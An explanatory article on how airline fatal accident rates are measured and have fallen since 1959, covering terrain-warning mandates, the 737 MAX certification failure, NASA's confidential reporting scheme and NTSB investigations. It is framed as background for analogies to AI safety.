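# The long fall in airline fatal accident rates and its use as an analogy for AI safety

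## How the fatal accident rate is measured and how far it has fallen

Jet airliners had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959. In recent years they have had about 0.1, or one per ten million departures. Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) cite this fall as evidence that a dangerous technology becomes safe through ordinary engineering, as manufacturers find and fix faults. Others credit regulators, accident investigators and confidential reporting schemes, and argue that AI needs similar institutions. Both groups rely on the same statistic, which depends on which aircraft, flights and crashes are counted.

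### The rate and its course since 1959

An accident in the operation of an aircraft is fatal if it kills at least one person within 30 days. The victim can be someone outside the aircraft, such as the driver of a vehicle it hits. Statisticians usually leave out deliberate acts. The fatal accident rate is the number of fatal accidents per million departures (take-offs).

The fatal accident rate is measured per departure because most of the danger is near the ground. On a flight of an hour and a half, landing takes about 1 percent of the time, but 35 percent of fatal accidents in 2016–2025 happened during it, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Cruise takes 57 percent of the time and accounts for 10 percent of fatal accidents. A rate per hour or per mile would therefore improve whenever airlines flew longer routes, even if landings became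 no safer. AI has no agreed unit of exposure, so it has no comparable rate.

Boeing has published its summary every year since 1969, with data from 1959 onward. It covers jets heavier than 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) in passenger and cargo service. It excludes aircraft built in the Soviet Union, its successor states and China, because Boeing lacks operating data for them. It also excludes sabotage, hijacking, terrorism and military action. *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, an article by Werfelman for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, uses Boeing's figures to give a fatal accident rate of more than 35 per million departures in 1959 and less than 5 in 1969. The rate for 2025 is 0.09.

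The fatal accident rate fell from 35 to 5 in ten years, halving roughly every three and a half years. It then fell more slowly, taking another 56 years to go from 5 to about 0.1, which is an average of one halving a decade.

The 1959 rate is an unreliable baseline because few jets were flying. In a year with 200,000 departures, for example, a single fatal crash adds 5 per million to the rate. Even in 1965 the world's jets made only 1.8 million flights, compared with 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). The 1959 rate also describes a new kind of aircraft in its first years of service, when most airliners still had propellers. Neither manufacturer's series includes those propeller aircraft, and Werfelman gives no rate for them, saying only that accidents were frequent in the early post-war years, so we can't tell from these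 sources whether the first jets were more dangerous than the aircraft they replaced. Measured from 1969, the rate has fallen by about 98 percent, rather than more than 99.

Some sources cite a much smaller decline. Boeing reports that the fatal accident rate fell 60 percent, but that compares 2016–2025 with the decade before it. Werfelman, citing the previous edition of Boeing's report, says the rate fell 65 percent between 1975 and 2024 while departures rose 23 percent. The small rise in departures shows that these dates are wrong, since jet flights in Airbus' data have more than quadrupled since 1975.

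### Counting the fatal accidents of 2025

Boeing lists three fatal accidents in 33.1 million departures for 2025. On January 29 a PSA Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and three on the helicopter. In October an ACT Airlines Boeing 747 freighter veered off the runway in Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle, killing two people in the vehicle but nobody on the aircraft. In November a UPS freighter lost an engine on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing its crew of three and at least eleven people on the ground.

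That list omits the year's deadliest crash, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 that came down just after take-off from Ahmedabad on June 12, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing leaves out accidents still categorized as "unknown or undetermined", and Flight 171 had been given that category by an expert group that classifies accidents for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. Airbus leaves it out for the same reason. The investigation was still going on in late July 2026, according to AeroSafety World's *Mixed Results* (2026).

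The exclusion can be temporary. EgyptAir Flight 804 crashed in 2016 and has only recently entered Boeing's data, after the expert group reclassified it as a fire. But the rule removes the least understood crashes from the most recent years, so the rates for those years may rise once investigators finish. With Flight 171 included, Boeing's rate for 2025 would be 0.12 instead of 0.09, and its count of deaths on board would rise from 67 to 308.

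ICAO counts four fatal accidents in 2025 and a rate of 0.11, which is close to Boeing's figures but based on a different set of flights. ICAO covers scheduled flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kilograms, so it includes smaller propeller aircraft and excludes the two freighters on Boeing's list, which Boeing classes as charter flights. ICAO's total of 387 deaths equals the combined toll of the Washington collision, Air India 171, an Angara Airlines Antonov that flew into the ground in Russia (48 dead) and a Lanhsa turboprop that crashed into the sea off Honduras (12 dead). If those are ICAO's four accidents, only one of them is also on Boeing's list.

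The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counts more kinds of flights than Boeing does, including charter flights, cargo flights and turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines. It recorded eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or 0.21 per million, more than double Boeing's figure. Four of the eight involved jets (the three in Boeing's count plus Air India 171), and four involved turboprops. Including turboprops raises the rate because they had about four times as many accidents of all kinds per flight as jets did in 2025.

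Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) covers an even wider range of aircraft, with every model certified for more than 14 passengers, including some old piston-engined types. It counts 12 fatal accidents but gives no rate.

| Series | Coverage | Fatal accidents, 2024 | Fatal accidents, 2025 | Rate per million, 2025 | Air India 171 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Western-built jets over 60,000 lb | – | 3 | 0.09 | Excluded |
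| Airbus | Western-built jets with over 40 seats | 4 | 3 | 0.09 | Excluded |
| ICAO | Scheduled flights, aircraft over 5,700 kg | 10 | 4 | 0.11 | Included |
| IATA | Commercial jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg | 7 | 8 | 0.21 | Included |
| Flight Safety Foundation | Airliners for more than 14 passengers | 15 | 12 | – | Included |

IATA's count rose in 2025, while the other organisations' counts fell. The organisations also classify crashes differently. Flight Safety Foundation recorded six accidents in 2025 in which pilots lost control in flight, five of them fatal, while IATA recorded none. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts Air India 171 and the Lanhsa crash in a residual category, which it uses mainly when there is too little information to assign another.

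Rates for all accidents, fatal or not, are even less stable, because they depend on how much damage counts as an accident. IATA (2025) first reported 1.13 accidents per million flights for 2024. A year later, using new criteria and revised flight data, it changed that rate to 1.42. The number of fatal accidents in 2024 was seven in both editions, which is a good reason to prefer fatal accidents for long comparisons.

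### Chance in the yearly count

Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025. ICAO calls this a significant achievement, but with numbers this small, the drop could be due to chance alone.

If fatal accidents happen independently and the underlying risk stays constant, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. With an average of four, yearly counts of two or six are unremarkable. A count of four is consistent with any true average from about 1.1 to 10.2 at the 95 percent confidence level. Over ICAO's 38 million flights, that is 0.03 to 0.27 fatal accidents per million flights, and ICAO's rate for 2024 was 0.27. If the risk had been the same in both years, there would still have been about an 18 percent chance of a split at least as uneven as ten and four. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because a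 shared design fault can cause more than one crash.

Figures for longer periods are more reliable, which is why Airbus uses ten-year moving averages. Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025, for which the same calculation gives a range of roughly 21 to 44. It counts about twice as many in the decade before. Chance does not plausibly explain a difference that large, particularly as departures rose by 22 percent. IATA's five-year averages show the rate improving from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

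The safer flying becomes, the longer it takes to detect a change in the fatal accident rate. At 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and 35 million flights a year, airlines should expect three or four fatal accidents annually. If the risk halved, it would take about seven years of data both before and after the change to distinguish the difference from chance variation.

### Deaths, and the risk to a passenger

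ICAO's count of deaths rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, even though fatal accidents fell by more than half, because Air India 171 alone killed 260 people. The other three fatal accidents killed 127. Yearly death totals vary even more than accident counts, since the crash of one full wide-body aircraft can kill more people than all the year's other accidents combined. For 2023, ICAO had reported just 72 deaths. Flight Safety Foundation's broader data show the same pattern. It counted 12 fatal accidents in 2025, close to the 2020–2024 average of 11.8 a year, but 420 deaths on board, compared with an average of 173.

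Aircraft size is only part of the explanation. IATA's "fatality risk" counts each accident as the share of people on board who died, so a crash with no survivors counts as one whether the aircraft carried 20 people or 200. This measure rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Multiplying by the number of flights gives the equivalent of a little over two crashes with no survivors in 2024 and between six and seven in 2025. IATA counted about the same number of fatal accidents in both years, but those in 2025 killed, on average, a much larger share of the people on board.

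Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT who has long worked on airline safety statistics, measures a passenger's chance of being killed by the death risk per boarding, which is the number of passenger deaths divided by the number of passenger boardings. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published the latest figures in 2024, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* The risk was one in 350,000 in 1968–1977. For later periods, AeroSafety World's *Steady Improvement* gives the risk as one in 750,000 in 1978–1987, one in 1.3 million in 1988–1997, one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007, one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

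In a passage that Fortune (2025) quotes, the paper calls this "an aerial version of Moore's Law", with the risk halving about every decade. The figures support this, since the total improvement is 39-fold, or one halving every nine years between the midpoints of the first and last periods. The pace was uneven, with a gain of 1.7 times between the second and third periods and 2.9 times between the fourth and fifth.

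Unlike Boeing's rate, Barnett's measure includes deliberate attacks and ignores crashes in which no passenger dies, such as the two freighter accidents of 2025. The two have still fallen at almost the same speed since the late 1960s, so the fall is unlikely to be a product of definitions. Barnett has also pointed out a weakness of any plain ratio of passengers killed to passengers carried, which is that it depends on how full the crashed plane was. NEXTOR's slides *World Airline Safety* (2019) give the example of a Boeing 737 that hits a mountain, killing 150 passengers if it is full and 50 if it is one-third full, though the failure of safety is the same. IATA's fatality risk and a simple count of fatal accidents both avoid this problem.

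### Regional differences and the total toll

A world average hides large differences between regions. Boeing assigns each accident to the region where the airline has its headquarters, and for 2016–2025 it gives these figures:

| Region of the airline | Fatal accidents | Rate per million departures | Deaths on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 8 | 0.08 | 550 |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 8 | 0.09 | 183 |
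| Europe and North Atlantic | 8 | 0.11 | 21 |
| South America | 3 | 0.21 | 76 |
| Middle East | 3 | 0.23 | 128 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 1 | 0.37 | 157 |
| Western and Central Africa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rates in the bottom two rows are uncertain because they are based on so few fatal accidents. Eastern and Southern Africa had one, and Western and Central Africa had none. But airlines from Western and Central Africa made only about half a million departures in the decade, so even at the world average rate they would have been expected to have only 0.05 fatal accidents. The region's fatal accident rate was between 13 and 15 per million departures in each of the two preceding decades. In 2016–2025, its jets still had 23 accidents of all kinds per million departures, compared with about one worldwide.

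Barnett's figures, which include propeller aircraft, show the gap more clearly. MIT News' *Study*, an article on the 2024 paper, describes three tiers of countries. In the top two, which include the United States, the European Union, China, India and Brazil, there was about one death per 80 million boardings in 2018–2022. In the third, which covers all other countries, the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times that of the top tier. The third tier has been improving at about the same proportional rate as the leaders, so it is getting safer but not catching up.

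Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents and 30,434 deaths on board in 998 million departures from 1959 through 2025. The last ten years account for nearly 30 percent of those departures but less than 5 percent of the fatal accidents. The data exclude turboprops, Soviet-built aircraft and deliberate attacks, so the full death toll of airline flying is higher.

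## What made flying safer: engineering, training and regulation

Much of the safety equipment on an airliner is there because of earlier crashes. Investigators found a cause shared by several crashes, engineers designed a remedy, regulators required it across the fleet, and crashes of that type became rare. The best-documented example is controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water, usually without realising how close it is. Regulators required one remedy in 1974 and a much better one in 2000.

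### Terrain warnings

The first remedy was the ground proximity warning system, which the engineer Don Bateman began developing in the 1960s. A radio altimeter measures the distance to the ground directly below the aircraft, and an alarm sounds if that distance shrinks too fast. In December 1974 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and regulates airlines, ordered airlines to install the system on large turbine-powered aircraft. The rule took effect a year later.

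FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000) traces the rule on ground proximity warning systems to studies from the early 1970s and to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the main justification was a 1972 crash in the Florida Everglades. Accounts of the rule often begin with a later crash, that of TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 that hit a mountain near Washington on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, according to AOPA, but the FAA published the rule only 17 days after the crash, so work on it must have started earlier.

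Porter and Loomis (1981) report in *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)* that airlines had 17 such crashes in the United States or involving US carriers in 1971–1975, and two in 1976–1980. In one of those two, the alarm sounded and the crew ignored it. Porter and Loomis put the probability that so large a drop happened by chance at less than seven in a million. That matches a calculation that treats 17 as the exact expected number. Allowing for chance in both periods raises the probability to about one in 2,700, which is still very small. However, regulators acted because the early 1970s had been unusually bad, so some improvement was likely anyway.

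The FAA also introduced a second warning system in those years, which used air traffic control radar to alert controllers when an aircraft was too low. Porter and Loomis looked for mentions of both systems in the files of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme that NASA runs for the FAA. They judged that each system's warnings had prevented a probable disaster in three incidents. The cockpit device therefore can't account for all of the fall from 17 to two.

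Pilots complained about false alarms from ground-warning systems, and one said the device was more likely to cause an accident than prevent one. *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) found no evidence that a false alarm had caused an accident.

The system's larger weaknesses were that it sensed only the ground below, so it gave little warning of a steep mountain ahead, and that many aircraft didn't have it. The FAA had exempted smaller turboprops, assuming they could climb away from danger more easily, and did not require the system on those with ten or more seats until 1992. Young (2025), in the series *80 Years of Aviation Safety*, describes a Dutch study of 156 terrain crashes worldwide from 1988 to 1994, in which 75 percent of the aircraft lacked the system.

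Bateman's next version compared the aircraft's position with a digital map of the world's terrain, so it could warn of high ground well ahead. Getting the maps was the hardest part, and Russia's sale of formerly secret Soviet military data was a breakthrough, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Don Bateman* (2023). American Airlines at first declined to buy the new system, but changed its mind after one of its Boeing 757s hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. The older system on board had sounded its warning too late.

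Two studies for the FAA estimated that the map-based system could have prevented 95 to 100 percent of the terrain crashes they examined from 1985–1995. In 2000 the FAA required it on all turbine aeroplanes at the larger airlines and, with a few exceptions such as firefighting, on US-registered turbine aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats. Owners of existing aircraft had until March 2005 to install it, more than nine years after Cali. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)* (Potter, 2006) gives January 2007 as the deadline in the equivalent ICAO standard.

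The evidence for this second system is stronger. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) counted ten terrain crashes of commercial jets in four years, none of them in an aircraft with a working map-based system, although more than 90 percent of jets had one. Jets without it tended to belong to airlines that were less safe in other ways. But even if this made them ten times as likely to hit terrain, and the system itself did nothing, the chance that all ten crashes would involve unequipped jets would be only about one in 600.

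The system's perfect record ended in July 2010, when an Airblue A321 flew into hills near Islamabad, killing 152 people, after the crew failed to respond to repeated warnings. Even so, Airbus found that the ten-year average rate of fatal terrain crashes fell by 94 percent between 2005 and 2025, from 0.12 to 0.007 per million flights. Over the same period, the share of flights without modern navigation and terrain warnings fell from 32 percent to 1 percent. If all terrain crashes happened on those flights, at a constant rate per flight, the overall rate would be expected to fall by 97 percent.

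### Engines, collision avoidance and crews

Turbine engines have far fewer moving parts than the piston engines they replaced, and fail less often. Werfelman lists turbine engines, pressurised cabins and radar among the wartime inventions that made early post-war flying safer. Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* (2026) attributes much of the improvement since the 1980s to better-engineered aircraft and engines, and to electronics that present information to pilots more clearly.

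Collision-avoidance equipment went through a similar cycle to terrain warnings. In 1986 an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, and Congress then required the equipment on large airliners. The device sends signals to nearby aircraft and uses the time the replies take to calculate how far away they are and when they will be closest. If two equipped aircraft are on course to collide, it directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. It doesn't give these instructions very close to the ground, where a descent could be fatal. The 2025 collision near Washington happened at about 300 feet, well below the height at which the instructions stop.

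Flight simulators let pilots practise engine failures and other emergencies that are too dangerous to rehearse in the air. Boeing counts 42 fatal accidents on training, test, ferry and similar flights since 1959, but none in 2016–2025. The move to simulators probably explains part of that change. Its effect on passenger flights is harder to measure. *Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* argues that simulation has made a major contribution to safety and illustrates this with a chart of fatal accidents worldwide, but the chart could be used to make the same argument for almost any other innovation of the period.

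Crew resource management trains crews to share tasks and to question one another, including the captain. In the Everglades crash, the crew were so occupied with a landing-gear indicator that nobody noticed the aircraft descending. Airlines began adopting the training in the late 1970s and it became standard in the 1980s, although many in the industry were sceptical, according to Flight International. Nearly all major airlines eventually adopted it, so there is no good comparison group for measuring its effect.

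### Certification and the one-in-a-billion target

Fixing the causes of past crashes addresses only dangers that have already killed people. Certification, in which a regulator approves an aircraft design before the aircraft may carry passengers, is meant to catch faults earlier. Under the FAA's rules for airliners, any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA has long interpreted this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

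According to European guidance, airliners historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one serious accident caused by systems per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one per billion flight hours.

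The target therefore applies to each type of failure separately and does not cover pilot error or most other causes of crashes. It is much lower than the overall fatal accident rate. Boeing's three fatal accidents in 78.3 million flight hours in 2025 amount to about 38 per billion hours.

No manufacturer can show by test flying that a failure happens only once in a billion hours. The jets in Boeing's data have flown 1.97 billion hours since 1959, so a failure at exactly that rate would have happened about twice. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, for example, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The result is reliable only if the assumptions are correct, including that the parts fail independently and that the pilots respond as expected when something breaks.

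### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, showed how certification can fail. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control.

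Boeing had not classified an MCAS malfunction as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The design therefore did not have to meet the strictest standard, which requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful at low speeds, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change.

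The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' employees to carry out certification work on its behalf, since it has too few engineers to check everything itself. It delegated much of this work on the MAX to Boeing. In a September 2020 report, the majority staff of the US House transportation committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The company was under pressure to compete with Airbus and to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, so the people judging the design worked for a firm with a strong interest in having it approved.

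Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation. The MAX has had no fatal hull loss since, but its lifetime rate of such losses is still more than three times that of the previous 737 generation.

### Comparing old and new aircraft

Airbus divides jets into four generations. The first two have largely left service. The third, from 1980, brought electronic displays and computerised navigation. The fourth, from 1988, brought fly-by-wire controls, in which computers interpret the pilot's commands and can prevent a stall or an extreme bank. The third and fourth generations are both now flying in large numbers, so comparing them avoids most of the effect of changes in training, airports and air traffic control. Over the last ten years, the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents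 per million flights and the fourth had 0.04. Airbus' figures for the first two generations, 2.45 and 1.11, are not comparable because they come from earlier decades, before many of those changes.

Boeing's table gives lifetime fatal hull loss rates for individual aircraft types. A fatal hull loss is a fatal accident in which the aircraft is destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair.

| Aircraft | Generation (Airbus) | Fatal hull losses | Rate per million departures |
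|---|---|---|---|
| Retired types, including the 707, DC-8 and Comet | 1 and 2 | 211 | 3.04 |
| 737-100/-200 | 2 | 51 | 0.87 |
| Airbus A310 | 3 | 9 | 1.89 |
| 767 | 3 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 737-300/-400/-500 | 3 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 (737NG) | 3 | 11 | 0.08 |
| Airbus A320 family, original version | 4 | 14 | 0.07 |
| 737 MAX | 3 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Airbus A320neo family | 4 | 1 | 0.04 |

The retired jets' accident rate is about 40 times that of the A320 and 737NG families. But the retired jets made most of their flights when navigation, weather forecasting and training were worse, so the ratio is weak evidence of the effect of design alone.

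Aircraft of the same age can have very different records. The A310 and the 767 are twin-engined, wide-body jets that entered service within a year of each other, and Airbus puts both in the third generation. Yet the A310's rate is more than 14 times the 767's. Several of the A310 losses were at Kenya Airways, Sudan Airways, Yemenia and other airlines in poorer countries, where crash rates are higher for every type. In IATA's data for 2021–2025, African airlines had 38 times as many jet accidents of all kinds per flight as North Asian airlines. Differences between operators and regions can therefore easily exceed the gap between the third and fourth generations.

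The comparison also comes from a manufacturer with a stake in it. Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of generation-four flights in 2025, while the third generation covers most Boeing narrow-bodies, including the MAX, which entered service in 2017. The original A320 family and the 737NG, which do similar work, have almost identical lifetime accident rates. Fly-by-wire may still make a difference, because the A320 entered service about a decade earlier and so flew more in the years when flying was more dangerous.

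Fly-by-wire protection is designed to prevent crashes in which pilots lose control in flight, so it should reduce these more than other accidents. The rate of fatal loss-of-control crashes is 91 percent lower in generation four than in generation three, while the rate of fatal runway excursions, where an aircraft leaves the runway, is only 60 percent lower. If the 60 percent reflects general advantages such as better operators, fly-by-wire still appears to cut loss-of-control crashes by a further factor of about four.

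### Safety programmes, competition and audits

Institutions are harder to evaluate than equipment. The best-known US programme is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), in which government and industry analyse past accidents, rank possible remedies by how much risk they would remove, and agree on which to adopt. Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* traces the programme to a group that the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed in January 1997. At the time, the FAA aimed to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 percent within ten years.

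According to Bolt Flight's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (Cast)*, the FAA reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. The baseline must include years before 1998, because no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled US airline in 1998 itself. The mid-1990s were particularly bad, with the crashes of USAir 427, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800. The period also ends just before a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people.

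The fall was still large. US airlines probably did better than the worldwide trend, in which the risk of death per boarding halves about every decade. CAST is only one possible reason, and Bolt Flight also credits new aircraft technology and regulation. Terrain crashes were CAST's highest priority, but the NTSB had recommended the map-based warning system in 1996, before CAST existed. Adding up the benefits of Bateman's invention, the FAA's mandate and CAST would count many of the same avoided crashes three times.

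In 1978 Congress began removing federal control over US airlines' fares and routes, but the FAA's safety rules stayed in force. This deregulation therefore doesn't show what would happen without safety regulation. Critics feared that competition would lead airlines to economise on safety. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1992) and found no sign that flying had become more dangerous. However, her earlier study of 35 US airlines, *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), found that less profitable carriers tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller airlines. Studies disagreed about whether the new airlines that entered the market after deregulation were less safe than established ones.

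IATA runs an audit programme that checks airlines' management and operations. In 2025, airlines on its registry had 0.98 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. Well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit and to pass it, so the gap would exist even if auditing changed nothing. The gap may also reflect aircraft type, because turboprops have four times the accident rate of jets. IATA's figures imply that unaudited airlines made about 8 million flights and that turboprops made about 3.7 million. In the extreme case that unaudited airlines flew all the turboprops, this alone would raise their rate to about 2.4. A better test would follow the same airlines before and after their first audit.

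### How much of the fall can be explained

About 86 percent of the absolute fall in the fatal accident rate since 1959 had happened by 1969. Ground proximity warnings, collision-avoidance equipment, crew resource management and fly-by-wire airliners all came later. Plausible causes of the early fall include pilots' growing experience with jets, improvements to the first jet designs, and better radar and landing aids, but there is no good way to separate their effects. The 1959 rate is also unreliable.

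Since 1969, preventing terrain crashes has made the clearest contribution. Flight Safety Australia gives their rate among scheduled airlines as 1.5 per million departures in the 1960s and 0.15 in 2015. That drop is a little over a quarter of the fall in the overall rate, which went from just under 5 to about 0.1. This estimate is rough, because the two sets of figures cover different fleets, and navigation and radar also contributed.

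The move from third- to fourth-generation aircraft explains only a small part of the fall in accident rates. The overall rate has fallen about 50-fold since 1969. If fourth-generation aircraft had the third generation's current accident rate, the overall rate would be about 1.7 times as high as it is now. Even that probably overstates the effect of the technology, because safer airlines tend to have newer aircraft.

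Nobody has reliable figures for how much of the improvement came from engines, simulators, crew training, air traffic control or accident investigation, because these changes overlapped and spread gradually. Flight Safety Foundation (1992) described the worldwide rate of jet hull losses as roughly constant, at about 1.5 per million flights, for the 15 years to 1990, even though warning systems and crew resource management were spreading through US airlines at the time.

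The data also can't show how safe airliners would have become without regulators, because jet airliners have always had to meet certification and operating rules. The terrain case does show what a mandate can add. Bateman's company developed both warning systems before any regulator required them, and some airlines bought them voluntarily, but American Airlines turned down the better one until it lost an aircraft. Bateman told Flight International that the risk of terrain crashes had fallen by a factor of 100 at North American and western European airlines, where the system was compulsory. He said the risk had stagnated in much of the rest of the world, where many airlines had not fitted the system to their older aircraft.

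## Incident reporting and investigation, and the attempts to copy them for AI

TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974 because its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026).

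The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975 to spread safety warnings. But the FAA also enforces the rules, so a pilot who reports a mistake to it may be confessing to a violation. In April 1976 NASA, a neutral party with no power to punish anyone, began receiving the reports instead. The FAA still funds the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

### From report to alert

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can file reports with NASA. The agency says it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 53 percent came from airline and air taxi pilots and 3 percent from controllers.

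A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude breaks an FAA rule. The FAA can record a violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. FAA rules also prevent the agency from using the report itself against the pilot, except in cases of crimes and accidents.

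Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the pilot for details, which they could not do if reports were anonymous from the start. NASA then returns the part of the form with the pilot's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. It publishes the most useful reports in a database, without identifying details, and keeps only a broad classification of the rest.

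If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, but it can't order a correction. In 2023, for example, it told the FAA that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while waiting. The FAA said it would correct the charts. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

### What voluntary reports can show

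ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives about 25 times as many. Reports have grown much faster than air traffic, while fatal accidents per flight have fallen steeply, so the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. More people now know about the scheme, and they can file online.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a separate scheme, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* lists better safety, seasonal effects and lower participation as possible reasons. The penalty waiver also gives people a particular incentive to report events in which they broke a rule. Voluntary reports can therefore show that a hazard exists, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

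The number of accidents ASRS has prevented is also hard to estimate, and NASA calls it "unknowable". NASA says the scheme contributed to crew resource management, collision-avoidance equipment and a 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit conversation during critical phases of flight, but all three also had other origins, including crashes. The long plateau in worldwide jet hull losses up to 1990 came mostly after ASRS began, but few other countries had similar schemes then. Britain introduced one in 1982 and Canada in 1985, but neither country has enough fatal accidents for a useful before-and-after comparison. The best evidence for ASRS is therefore the individual hazards that were corrected after an alert.

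### Independent investigation

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. Its investigators can subpoena records and testimony, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and data. The airline, the manufacturer and the FAA supply experts to help establish the facts, but the NTSB writes the conclusions.

The National Transportation Safety Board has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, which contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1975. This independence matters because the FAA runs air traffic control and writes the safety rules, so its own decisions may have contributed to a crash the board is investigating.

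The NTSB identifies a probable cause but doesn't decide who is liable, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. BCS, the British professional body for computing, argues that people talk freely to air accident investigators because the conclusions cannot be the basis for prosecution. The American protection is narrower, because courts can admit the investigators' factual reports and prosecutors can conduct their own inquiries.

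The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them. The FAA has to respond to its recommendations, but it can refuse them.

### The 2025 collision near Washington

The collision between a jet and an Army helicopter, which killed 67 people, followed years of recorded near misses at Reagan National Airport. The NTSB reported in March 2025 that airliners took off or landed at the airport 944,179 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 15,214 cases, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, and in 85 cases they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

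The FAA already held these records. They came from tracking data instead of voluntary reports, so they can be used to calculate a rate: about 90 of the closest encounters per million take-offs and landings. But none of the encounters had ended in a collision, so they could have looked like evidence that the procedures worked. The FAA had no rule requiring a review of the helicopter route after a certain number of near misses.

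After a year-long investigation, the board published more than 19,000 pages of evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) gives 75 findings. One of the main recommendations concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. The FAA has required most aircraft in busy airspace to transmit these signals since 2020, but it does not require ADS-B In, the equipment that receives them. In a simulation of the collision, ADS-B In gave the jet's crew a first warning 59 seconds before impact.

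The FAA restricted helicopter flights on the route soon after the collision, but it had not agreed to require ADS-B In by September 2026. Shepardson (2026) reported in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* that the NTSB called the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations "unacceptable". Skores (2026) found in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump’s Marine One helicopter* that aircraft were still getting too close together.

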